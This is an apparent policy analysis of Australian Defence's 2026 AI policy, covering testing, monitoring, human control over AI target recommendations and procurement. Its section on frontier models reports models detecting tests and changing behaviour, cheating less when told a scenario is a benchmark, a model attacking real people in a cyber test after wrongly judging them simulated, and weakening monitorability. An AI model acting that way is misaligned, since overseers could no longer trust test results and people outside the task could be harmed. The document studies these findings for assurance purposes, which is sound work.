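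The remedy is to test each important condition separately, but the number of trials needed grows quickly. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of four kinds of weather takes about 12,000 flights without a failure. Most projects could not afford that many live flights. They could use simulation to look for the worst conditions, run the live flights in those, and forbid use in untested conditions.

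Strictly, the count of clean trials starts again at zero with each new version of the model. The old results are still informative if the change is small, but the formula cannot show how much of the evidence carries over. Testers could replay the recorded flights through the new version in an afternoon. But if the supplier used the same recordings to fix the old version's faults, a clean replay would mostly show that those faults were fixed. Defence should therefore keep some recordings that the supplier never receives.

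Some systems change too quickly for acceptance tests, which assume that engineers can establish how a system behaves and then fix that behaviour. The Strategist says that the models in cognitive electronic warfare systems evolve by the hour, while traditional systems usually receive quarterly updates. If a jammer keeps learning, the testers' model of its behaviour would be out of date within hours.

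Defence can let the jammer keep learning and still test it. Engineers can set fixed limits on what the learning part can do, such as which frequencies it may jam and how much power it may use. Testers can then check that the jammer stays within those limits whatever its model has learned. This would show that it does not block the ADF's own radios, though not that it will defeat an unfamiliar drone. Blocking those radios is usually more dangerous to the people nearby than failing to stop a drone, so it is a sensible focus for testing.

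### Frontier models that recognise a test

Unlike a simple drone detector, a frontier model can often distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently as a result. This ability, known as evaluation awareness, complicates testing.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can distinguish tests from real use. It was a project by the research group LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models before their release. The researchers gathered 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify such records. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The weakest models scored 76% and the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89%. Within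 each developer's family of closed models, the newest did best. The real-use records came from public sources, mostly chats and coding sessions, so the scores for military work could be higher or lower.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months, Chinese models had come close to US models in their ability to game safety tests.

Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% of cases.

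Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described as very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was put in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when a line was added stating that the situation was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

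Anthropic audited another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.2, with tools that examine a model's internal activity. The audit linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But as Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

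Models do not always behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But it mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognise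 the test.

Defence therefore has no standard discount to apply to a test result, and more trials would not help. If a model can detect tests, 3,000 trials without a failure may show only that it fails less than once in 1,000 times when it classifies the situation as a test. Military tests could be especially easy to detect because exercises often use invented countries and scheduled enemy attacks.

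A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat a real operation as an exercise. Something like this happened in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task during a UK AISI cyber test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of the test in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. A military model with the same fault might treat a hospital's network as part of a training scenario.

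### Making tests more like real use

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work. Li and colleagues describe a technique that takes a real conversation, removes the last answer and has the model under test write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examined a related approach and found that GPT-5.2 identified simulated deployments as tests much less often than it did traditional tests. On all three measures, the rate was at most 2.6 times the rate for real use.

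Defence could fairly easily test a model for office work on real examples, because staff produce thousands of requests. It has far fewer records of combat. During an operation, it could run a model without showing staff the recommendations, and later compare these with what the staff decided and what happened. This would test the model in real conditions without a bad recommendation harming anyone. Defence would still need trials with people to learn how staff behave once they start relying on the model.

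*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Defence could try this only if its contract gave it access to the model's internal workings or required the supplier to run the experiment.

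Australia could develop these methods with the UK. In May 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to work on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. The Australian institute is not part of Defence, and the policy does not mention it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that the company combines fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, because each method has gaps. Defence's layers rest on much the same reasoning, and the policy's "ongoing assurance" would have to catch what the tests missed. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article,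 add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

Military AI can be harder to monitor remotely than commercial AI, which a company can watch from a data centre and shut down within minutes. A submarine on patrol may be out of contact for weeks, so any monitoring system has to be on board, and the crew must have the authority and training to act on its warnings.

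## Human control when AI recommends a target

Tests and monitoring will miss some of an AI system's faults, and the person using it may be the last one able to catch them. How much that person can do depends on the control model, the policy's term for how a user and an AI system interact, how people exercise control while the system operates, and how the system works with other machines. The Accountable Officer chooses the control model for each system.

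### The control models

The Department of Defence lists examples of control models but does not define them. The models' names have fairly settled meanings elsewhere, and the defence of a base against drones can illustrate them.

With a human in the loop, the software detects a drone and an operator must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, the software fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The policy classes both as direct human oversight and supervision. In human–machine teaming, people and software share a task and may swap roles during it. For example, the software might track the drones while the operator works out which ones are decoys. In machine–machine teaming, systems pass work to each other, as when a radar hands a target to an interceptor that steers itself. People then control the machines mostly in advance, by deciding where they may operate, what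 they may attack and when they must stop.

If the drones come into view 50 seconds before they reach the base, and an operator needs eight seconds to check each one, the operator can approve shots at only six. If ten arrive together, four get through. Letting the software fire under supervision solves that problem, but the operator still has time to check only six drones properly, and a mistake about any of the others now leads to a shot.

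This is a good reason not to demand human approval for every shot. But Defence set no minimum level of human control for the use of force. An Accountable Officer may choose any of these models for a weapon, as long as the weapon is lawful and the officer accepts the remaining risk. The technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations are supposed to guide the choice. The policy does not mention how long the user will have to decide, what evidence the user can see, or whether the user can refuse, so a targeting tool counts as having a human in the loop even if the user has only five seconds to decide.

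### Three wordings for the human role

The United States has tried to define the minimum level of human control. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As an article in The Cove explains, armed forces must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgement.

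A commander can do this without approving each target. For example, they might establish that only enemy vehicles are in a valley, then launch a weapon that attacks any vehicle it finds there for the next ten minutes. The commander still has to understand what the weapon will do and decide that this use of force is justified. The directive is about weapons, so it may not apply to a separate program that only recommends targets.

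The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, requires "appropriate human oversight". It expressly covers AI in decision-support tools, so it would apply to a target recommendation. Oversight suggests that the commander must be able to tell when the system is going wrong and stop it, which is hard without some information that the system did not produce. Britain also uses the third wording, "meaningful human control". The Cove quotes the ministry's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) as calling for such control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

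In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. "Meaningful" has no agreed threshold, but it is usually read to require that a commander have enough information, enough time and a real power to refuse. This is the most demanding of the three wordings because a commander who approves a strike without being able to check it has not exercised meaningful control, even though a human made the decision.

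An article in Just Security describes human control more broadly, as a series of judgements that software developers, commanders and operators make over the whole life of a system. On this view, a quick approval might be good enough if developers and commanders had made careful choices beforehand. This is realistic about how armed forces work, but it also makes it easier for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked a particular target.

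The Cove article calls the American, British and NATO wordings "siblings" that rest on the same law of armed conflict but imply different procedures, training and records. It treats meaningful human control separately, as a legal proposal with concrete consequences for procurement, training and authorisation, and does not recommend that Australia adopt it as a standard of its own. "Appropriate" and "meaningful" are about equally vague, but a state can largely decide for itself what is appropriate, whereas many supporters of meaningful human control want it to become a binding rule.

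### Ninety seconds to decide

In July 2026, The Cove published a sequel to its article *The 90-Second War*, which argued that every member of the ADF has a duty to understand AI. The sequel begins with an Australian commander in a coalition headquarters. At 2.47 am, an ally's AI model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list the headquarters has been working on since the previous shift. An ally's intelligence team, whose members the commander has never met, has spent 16 hours building a picture of activity around it.

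The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, improvises a question for the ally's intelligence staff, and then authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, with no more harm to civilians than estimated. The commander thinks about it for the next six months. The author attributes the good result partly to luck, since the next commander might improvise a worse procedure.

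US experience suggests that AI can speed up targeting. US Central Command used the AI model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before that war, some American units using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The paper adds that in the Iran war, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

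The Cove article found no published Australian standard for the commander's decision. The March 2026 policy contains principles but no operational standard. The ADF's doctrine documents on targeting and on the law of armed conflict would be the natural place for one, but neither settles what a commander must do when the recommendation comes from AI, the tool belongs to an ally and only seconds remain. Defence is still reviewing its doctrine. Australia has not publicly chosen between its allies' wordings, so in practice, according to the article, Australians deployed with allies follow whichever standard the ally built into the tool.

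This finding covers only published doctrine, and classified orders or rules of engagement may well go further. The law already covers the strike. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply, and the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. But the published documents do not set out which questions a commander should ask in 90 seconds, or what to do if nobody can answer them.

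### What a score of 0.94 means

A model's score of 0.94 works as a probability if testers have established that about 94% of recommendations with that score turn out to be right, which engineers call being calibrated. A tired commander might misread the score as a 94% chance that the strike would be lawful. But a calibrated score for "this is a rocket launcher" measures only how likely the object is to be a rocket launcher, not whether a family is asleep next door.

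Accuracy figures can also mislead when real targets are rare. Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 1% are real targets, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both targets and harmless vehicles. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 targets. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless vehicles, which is 495. That makes 590 alerts, of which only 95, or about 16%, are correct:

P(target | alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

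If 1% of the vehicles were real targets, only about one in six alerts would be correct, even if the classifier matches its stated accuracy. If 10% were real targets, 68% of alerts would be correct, and if half were, 95% would be. For 95% of alerts to be correct when only 1% of the vehicles are real targets, the classifier would have to flag about 1 in 2,000 harmless vehicles instead of 1 in 20.

The same problem affects a calibrated score. Suppose testers calibrated the ally's model on images in which half the objects were real targets. The odds of a target then started at even, so a score of 0.94, or odds of 94 to 6, means that the evidence multiplied them by about 16. If the armed forces use the model where only 1 in 100 objects is a target, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to about 16 to 99, a probability of 14%.

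The target in The Cove's scenario was one of seven on a list after 16 hours of surveillance, not a random vehicle, so the share of real targets among such candidates was presumably far above 1%, and the score of 0.94 may have been about right. But the commander cannot tell from the score alone. They would need to know how the target got onto the list and whether the model had already used the surveillance to calculate its score. If it had, treating the surveillance as separate confirmation would count the same evidence twice.

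If a second, independent method is also right 95% of the time and also identifies the vehicle as a target, the probability that the vehicle is a target rises from 16% to about 78%. The gain is much smaller if the second method makes the same mistakes as the first, as an analyst might when looking at the same blurred image. A commander with time for only one question would probably learn more by asking what else shows that the vehicle is a target than by asking about the score.

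### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias partly determines whether a commander would ask that question. It can lead people to act on a bad recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which consistently found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Defence may therefore find that users check a targeting tool less carefully as its performance improves.

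People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A procedure that only taught commanders to distrust AI could therefore also lead to civilian deaths.

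In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Australian Army Journal* (2026), Ned Dobos and colleagues describe an Australian experiment that found no sign that people trusted AI too much, and they suggest that people may sometimes rely on it too little. The 2024 experiment tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 short video clips while playing a gunner who was protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. A person appeared carrying a gun or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The trainees could click a mouse to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an AI vision system would add, and some of those labels were wrong.

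Neither correct nor incorrect labels measurably changed how often trainees made the right decision. The object the person was carrying often had a large effect. In the first series of clips, trainees were more likely to wrongly shoot someone holding a camera than to wrongly spare someone holding a rifle.

This is some comfort to people who worry that soldiers will obey whatever appears on the screen, but the researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. More importantly, the trainees could see the person for themselves, whereas the commander in The Cove's scenario has to rely on an ally's account of 16 hours of surveillance. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues,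 2026), the longer report on the same experiments, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify a military target, then gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, including Australia, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

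Military education may be the reason, since all West Point cadets learn about AI, but the comparison cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy, and the two groups took part at different times, while AI was becoming more familiar to the public. A survey that took a median of 12 minutes also cannot reproduce the pressure of a real strike. The two experiments suggest that automation bias is not inevitable among young officers, but they provide little evidence about an experienced commander who has seen a tool succeed many times and has seconds to decide on its next recommendation.

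The record from real wars is disputed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that staff were approving suggestions from the Lavender system in Gaza after checks of about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders chose to accept. If so, the most important human judgement was the commanders' choice of those levels, made before analysts reviewed any names.

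### Five draft procedures

The Cove's author offers five procedures for units to try and adapt while they wait for new doctrine:

1. **Call and response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about its data. The commander acknowledges each one before authorising a strike.
2. **Bias flag.** Staff tag a recommendation if its training data has an unknown source, if it comes from an ally, or if the model has recently been updated. The tag does not stop the strike, but it changes what staff must record and when they must review the strike afterwards.
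3. **Second pair of eyes.** A second officer must agree to strikes above a set threshold, such as a certain level of expected civilian harm. A recommendation from an ally could also count.
4. **Legal script.** The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the unit's own checks show a lawful target without relying on the AI, and whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike whatever standard the ally uses. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
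5. **Review record.** After each strike, the unit records the model, its score and how staff checked the target. Higher headquarters combines the records and uses them to improve doctrine.

The legal script is the best of the five because its first question is about the independent evidence that the score cannot provide. It is also the hardest to fit in, because a legal officer with only 30 seconds has six seconds for each question and its answer. A unit could save time by answering the questions about data and rules of engagement before the shift, leaving only those about this target and the people near it.

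Call and response ensures that nobody overlooks a warning, but reading "zero point nine four" aloud could make the number seem more authoritative. It would help to also read out how often past recommendations with similar scores were right. In a coalition where most of the tools belong to an ally, almost every recommendation would carry a bias flag, and staff would soon stop noticing it. A second officer who sees the same screen as the first may add little, for the same reason as the analyst with the blurred image.

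Over time, the review record could show whether recommendations with scores near 0.94 are right about 94% of the time, though it would not help the commander on the night of the decision. This check works only for strikes where someone can later establish what the target was. The unit should also record the recommendations that commanders rejected, because otherwise it would not learn how often a refusal was a mistake.

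The author also wants Defence to publish a framework setting out the required procedure for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role. Five phases, three tempos and three roles would give 45 entries, which the author leaves for Defence to fill in. The framework would supply much of what the policy's control models lack, because it would account for the time available. The author adds that training must protect a commander's judgement from the system's influence, since staff can follow every step and still not think clearly.

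The Strategist suggests building thresholds into decision-support software, so that people must review a recommendation before anyone acts on it. A hurried officer could not skip this step as they could a spoken procedure. But it only works if Defence can change the software, and the tool in The Cove's scenario belongs to an ally. Even then, the officer could click "reviewed" without looking at the recommendation.

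### Choices made before the recommendation arrives

Before an operator sees a recommendation, other people have decided which data the model uses, how many options it offers, and whether the screen shows reasons against a strike as well as for it. Assaad and colleagues call this the "choice architecture" of military decisions, and ask whether operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". Their special issue of the Australian Army Journal includes two articles on the subject.

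Assaad and Hepworth's article, *AI-DSS and the Erosion of Technical Integrity* (2026), concerns AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS). In Australian military engineering, technical integrity has traditionally meant that equipment is fit for service, safe and compliant with environmental rules. Engineers can inspect a rifle or an aircraft part against a specification, but a target recommendation is much harder to certify because its quality depends on the model, an ally's data and the analyst's phrasing of the request, any of which may have changed since the last test. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that corrupt or outdated data, hostile tampering and misaligned models can lead to attacks on the wrong target "even where a human remains formally in control".

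The other article, Bode and Nadibaidze's *Pathways Towards Ensuring Human Control and Judgement Across the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026), places human control at every stage of a system's life. In June, Bode (2026) told UN discussions in Geneva that people had paid too little attention to human agency, broadly the ability to make one's own choices and act on them. She linked it to practical steps during deployment and use. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) sets out best practices for policymakers, developers and users of military AI.

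A useful test of a control model is how much agency it gives commanders. A commander who can only accept or reject a recommendation has less agency than one who can request data from another sensor, delay the strike or choose a different target. Designers could provide those options, and trainers could make commanders practise using them. Trainers could also insert false recommendations into exercises to see who notices, although trainees would soon learn to expect some.

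Careful work at earlier stages makes a bad recommendation less likely, but it can't detect a civilian bus that arrived a minute ago. The duty to call off an unlawful attack still requires a person or a reliable system to check the target as it is now.

### Defence's account of who decides

Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* summarises what two Defence officials said in an August 2026 podcast. Paul Robards, the chief data integration officer, and Andrew Seedhouse, who heads the division for space, intelligence, national security and cyber, said that AI sorts through sensor data and ranks the options, but commanders have the final say. They also said that officers remain personally accountable for all decisions and that each option can be traced to its source data. Experimental systems run on test ranges with physical limits on what they can do, while office systems stay in isolated environments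 until they pass checks.

Defence's approach, as described in an interview, goes further than the policy, which does not require a commander to approve each target. It also partly addresses the concern about allied tools, because a commander who can open the original images does not have to rely on the score alone. However, an Accountable Officer could choose a different control model without breaching the policy.

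Traceability is more useful to an investigator than to a commander in a hurry, who cannot review 16 hours of surveillance in 90 seconds. A tool could show the three or four most important pieces of evidence, but then the software or its designers would be choosing what the commander sees. If the model has misread genuine images, a link to them helps only if someone has time to check them.

The officials' account works best for systems that Defence builds or controls. An ally may refuse to share the data behind its recommendation, perhaps to protect a human source. Defence could cover that case in the control model by requiring a commander who cannot access the source data to get independent confirmation before authorising a strike. The Cove article reminds readers that "you can say no", and a commander should normally do so if there is no time to get that confirmation.

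## How Defence is putting the policy into practice

The main criticism of the March 2026 policy is that it contains little about how Defence will put it into practice. A rule about getting independent confirmation before a strike, for example, is useful only if someone writes it into orders, teaches it and checks that units follow it. An article in The Conversation on 25 March found little on how the Army, Navy and Air Force would carry out the three requirements, or how the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, the part of Defence that turns prototypes into equipment for the forces, would do so. It called the policy "thin on implementation, compliance, monitoring, resourcing, or reporting". In July, an officer writing in The Cove called it "the right policy" but repeated the criticism.

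The criticism describes the document accurately. The policy has one page on governance, and much of that page lists outside bodies that scrutinise Defence. Within the Department of Defence, the policy makes the Defence AI Centre responsible for developing ways to monitor and assure compliance, but it gives no budget, staff numbers or timetable for this work. However, the centre was well over a year old by the time of the policy and had already produced several things that the policy does not mention.

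### The Defence AI Centre

Defence probably set up its AI Centre in July 2024 and launched it publicly some months later. The Australian Public Service Commission dates the centre to July, but InnovationAus (2024) reported it as new that December. In mid-2025, iTnews' *Defence's AI Centre hunts value in 1 billion unstructured documents* also put its start at the end of 2024.

The centre follows a "hub and spoke" model. A small central team coordinates projects and training, while the services and other parts of Defence develop and deploy their own AI. In mid-2025, the hub had a dozen full-time staff. It also draws on specialists in land, sea, air, space and cyber operations.

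In its first year, the centre helped to deliver five products:

- an AI playbook
- a register of AI
- training for senior leaders who may become Accountable Officers
- training for users
- a standards profile, which normally lists the technical standards an organisation has chosen and how it applies them

Defence also set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Board to govern its data and AI, including the centre's results.

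These products answer part of the criticism. The training for senior leaders is especially useful because the policy does not require any for Accountable Officers. It also shows that Defence was preparing people for the role months before it published the policy. The register could become the basis for monitoring. If each entry listed the system's Accountable Officer, its current version and the date someone last accepted its risks, the centre could quickly find systems that have no officer or use a newer model than the one their officer accepted. The Commission's short account does not describe what an entry contains.

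A dozen people could not check every system themselves. Suppose a proper check of one system's tests, records and training takes two people two weeks. Twelve people working 44 weeks a year could do 132 checks if they did nothing else, or 33 if they spent a quarter of their time on checks. The centre may have grown since mid-2025, but under this model most of the checking would still fall to the services. iTnews reported that some divisions were "fairly advanced" in AI and others were doing very little, so the quality of those checks would probably vary a good deal.

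In 2025, Paul Robards, the chief data integration officer, said publicly that Defence still had to work out whether one part of the organisation should be responsible for everything from office software to AI in military platforms. The 2026 policy partly settles this by making an Accountable Officer responsible for each system, but it does not expressly empower the centre to demand a project's records or stop a project that breaks the rules.

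The centre's two main jobs, governing Defence's use of AI and accelerating it, can also conflict. For example, Defence has about a billion files on a single platform, including plans, directives and risk assessments, and adds about two million documents a week. An AI tool that searched them could save staff a lot of time, but it could also combine several individually harmless documents into an answer that reveals a sensitive plan. If the centre promoted the tool, its staff would have a reason to be lenient when judging the tool's controls.

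Keeping both jobs together has merit because people who help with projects hear about problems early and know which rules are impractical. Defence could keep that advantage while having someone outside the centre check any system the centre sponsors. The board might be able to arrange this if some of its members do not run AI projects of their own.

### What Defence has published

In April 2026, the Department of Defence's *Artificial intelligence* web page listed the policy as its only resource and gave an email address for the centre. The policy's list of related documents includes the public Defence Data Strategy 2.0 but none of the centre's first-year products. Defence does not appear to have published the playbook, the register, the training material or the standards profile.

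The AI strategy also seems to have stayed internal. Defence was working on it in December 2024, and the Commission later described it as drafted, but it was not on the web page in April 2026. There is also no clear sign that Defence has published guidance on carrying out the policy. In June, The Strategist reported that the institutional rules for using AI under pressure "are still being written".

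Defence has good reason to keep some of this secret, because a full register would show an enemy which systems depend on AI and might be worth deceiving. But a standards profile is of little use to a company that cannot see it. Without naming any system, Defence could also publish how many AI systems it has, how many have an Accountable Officer, and how many incidents it reviewed in the past year. Without figures like these, outsiders cannot tell whether Defence is carrying out its policy.

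### How much money is going into AI

Aina Turillazzi, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, argues that Defence is integrating AI faster than it can govern it. She made this case in an April 2026 policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) and a June article for The Strategist. In the article, she claims that almost every line of the defence budget now funds AI, but that governance does not extend across those lines.

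Her figures come mainly from the Integrated Investment Program, the government's ten-year plan for buying military equipment. The April brief uses the 2024 program and the June article mostly uses the 2026 update. In the article, she writes that the update "adds" A$14–19 billion for theatre command and control, the systems through which commanders direct operations across a region. But the brief already gave A$11–15 billion for the same line. The new figure is therefore almost certainly a revised total, and the increase is only A$3–4 billion. Several other lines appear in both:

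| Planned spending, A$ billion | 2024 program, to 2033–34 | 2026 program, to 2035–36 |
|---|---|---|
| All capability investment | 330 | about 425 |
| Undersea warfare | 63–76 | 94–130 |
| Space and cyber | 27–36 | 27–38 |
| Theatre command and control | 11–15 | 14–19 |
| Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator | up to 3.8 | up to 4.3 |

The whole program grew by about 29%. Command and control grew by about 27%, the accelerator by 13%, and space and cyber by at most a few per cent. The later program covers a different ten years, so part of each increase may reflect rising prices. Undersea warfare grew much faster than the rest, but that line includes nuclear-powered submarines, which would be very expensive even without AI.

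These figures are also for planned spending. The government had approved only A$14 billion of the 2024 program's A$63–76 billion for undersea warfare by March 2026, according to a note in the brief. The budgets for individual projects are even less certain. Turillazzi takes several from a 2024 book chapter by Peter Layton, including A$1.99–3.15 billion for the Joint Air Battle Management System and A$1.33–1.99 billion for Distributed Ground Station Australia, which will process intelligence that aircraft collect. The brief also gives these amounts in another currency, so their precision probably comes from a conversion.

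These figures do not give a total for AI spending, because the money is included in larger projects. Most of the Army's AI funding, for example, is part of the modernisation of land forces and their command systems. The figures support Turillazzi's claim that AI is spread through the budget, but they cannot show how fast spending is growing.

The other half of her argument also needs qualifying. Her June article cites the Defence AI Centre and the Navy's strategy for robotics, autonomous systems and AI as "sensible foundations", but it does not mention the March policy, which on paper covers AI in every one of these budget lines. Her argument is stronger if it is about whether Defence has the resources to apply its rules. Defence plans to spend billions on systems that speed up decisions, and the only public figure for the resources of its AI governance hub is a dozen staff in 2025.

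### Brakes for a crisis

Turillazzi's main worry is that faster systems could escalate a crisis without anyone choosing to escalate or any software launching anything. Suppose China and Taiwan are close to war, and sensors pick up signs of missile activity. AI could send warnings through the allied networks within minutes, before analysts know what the signs mean. Leaders might then raise the readiness of their forces, and China might take that as preparation for an attack.

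The brief cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was probably false. Petrov had time to doubt the warning, but Australia is buying systems designed to reduce the time between detection and response.

She does not want Defence to slow down its adoption of AI. Among other changes, she proposes that decision-support software should have a "slow mode", which would demand stronger evidence before it raised an alert and force the software to display its uncertainty. An invented example shows the trade-off. A surveillance system examines 200 underwater contacts in a week, of which 10 are submarines:

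| | Submarines flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alerts that are right | Submarines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mode | 9 | 19 | 32% | 1 |
| Slow mode | 7 | 2 | 78% | 3 |

Slow mode removes most of the false alarms, but the system misses three submarines instead of one. This could be a good trade when a false alarm might start a war, but a very bad one when a submarine is about to attack. Using slow mode for software that defends a base against incoming missiles would be very dangerous. Defence would therefore have to decide for each function whether slow mode applies, and who can switch it on and off.

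The policy already allows an Accountable Officer to choose one control model for routine operations and another for a crisis. Users would have to practise both, because a model they first used during a crisis might cause more confusion than it prevented.

Turillazzi also wants software to keep an auditable record of how it produced important outputs, including the model version and its assumptions. The policy's traceability rule has a similar aim but does not specify what to record. She would add regular red teaming, in which a team tries to make the system or its users fail. In June, she called for a mechanism to audit high-stakes decisions that people make with AI assistance, including near misses.

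Turillazzi also proposes keeping higher-risk AI out of operations until the data it relies on meets the standards of OneDefence, a program to bring Defence's scattered data into one standard environment. If the Army recorded armed pickups as military vehicles and the Air Force recorded them as civilian, a model that used both sets of data could give different answers about the same pickup depending on whose records it drew on. This rule would be easier to check than most of the policy, but it could delay a useful system because of a problem in a database that the system's project team does not control.

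Finally, she wants Australia to state publicly which decisions it will not automate. The policy contains no such list. She argues that rivals fear what they cannot see. A Chinese naval commander who noticed Australian undersea drones could not tell whether they were protecting Australia's approaches or tracking submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A public commitment might ease that fear a little, but the commander could not inspect the software to confirm it, and the drones would still be able to track the submarines. The commitment would probably help the ADF more, because project teams would know from the start what they must not build.

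She mistakenly treats Article 36 as the source of a requirement for informed human judgement in targeting. The duties of people who decide on attacks come from other rules, including those on precautions. Her proposals do not depend on this argument.

### Putting the policy into contracts

Defence buys much of its AI from companies, which the policy does not bind. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, that companies make important design choices long before deployment, and that states therefore need a shared framework for responsible behaviour by industry. Until one exists, contracts are Defence's most direct way to influence those choices.

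Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, examined how purchasing could put such a policy into practice. Their report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) draws on policy documents, interviews with officials and other experts, and a closed workshop. Armed forces designed their purchasing systems for large pieces of hardware, which can take decades to deliver. The US Air Force's F-35 fighter, for example, went from concept in the mid-1990s to first delivery in 2011. Many governments now want to buy AI much faster, and to save time they might drop the checks that make its use responsible.

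Goussac and Boulanin argue that a government can use the same reforms to build those checks in. Officials who work more closely with companies can ask earlier whether they need AI at all, and if they buy software in repeated rounds, they can name who is responsible for each decision. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how governments are applying their commitments on responsible AI in these faster processes, so their idea is more a proposal than a proven method.

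The report divides a typical purchase into six phases. For Magpie, the fictional tool that labels vehicles in drone video, Defence could use them like this:

| Phase | What Defence could do |
|---|---|
| Assess the need | Record why analysts need automatic labels, and whether more analysts would solve the problem |
| Specify requirements | Set maximum error rates for civilian trucks and buses, by day and at dusk |
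| Invite bids | Publish the tests and required records, so that every bidder includes their cost |
| Choose a supplier | Run each bidder's model on video that no bidder has seen |
| Manage the contract | Require notice of every retrained version, access to test results and prompt reports of faults |
| Review | Use errors found in service to write the next specification |

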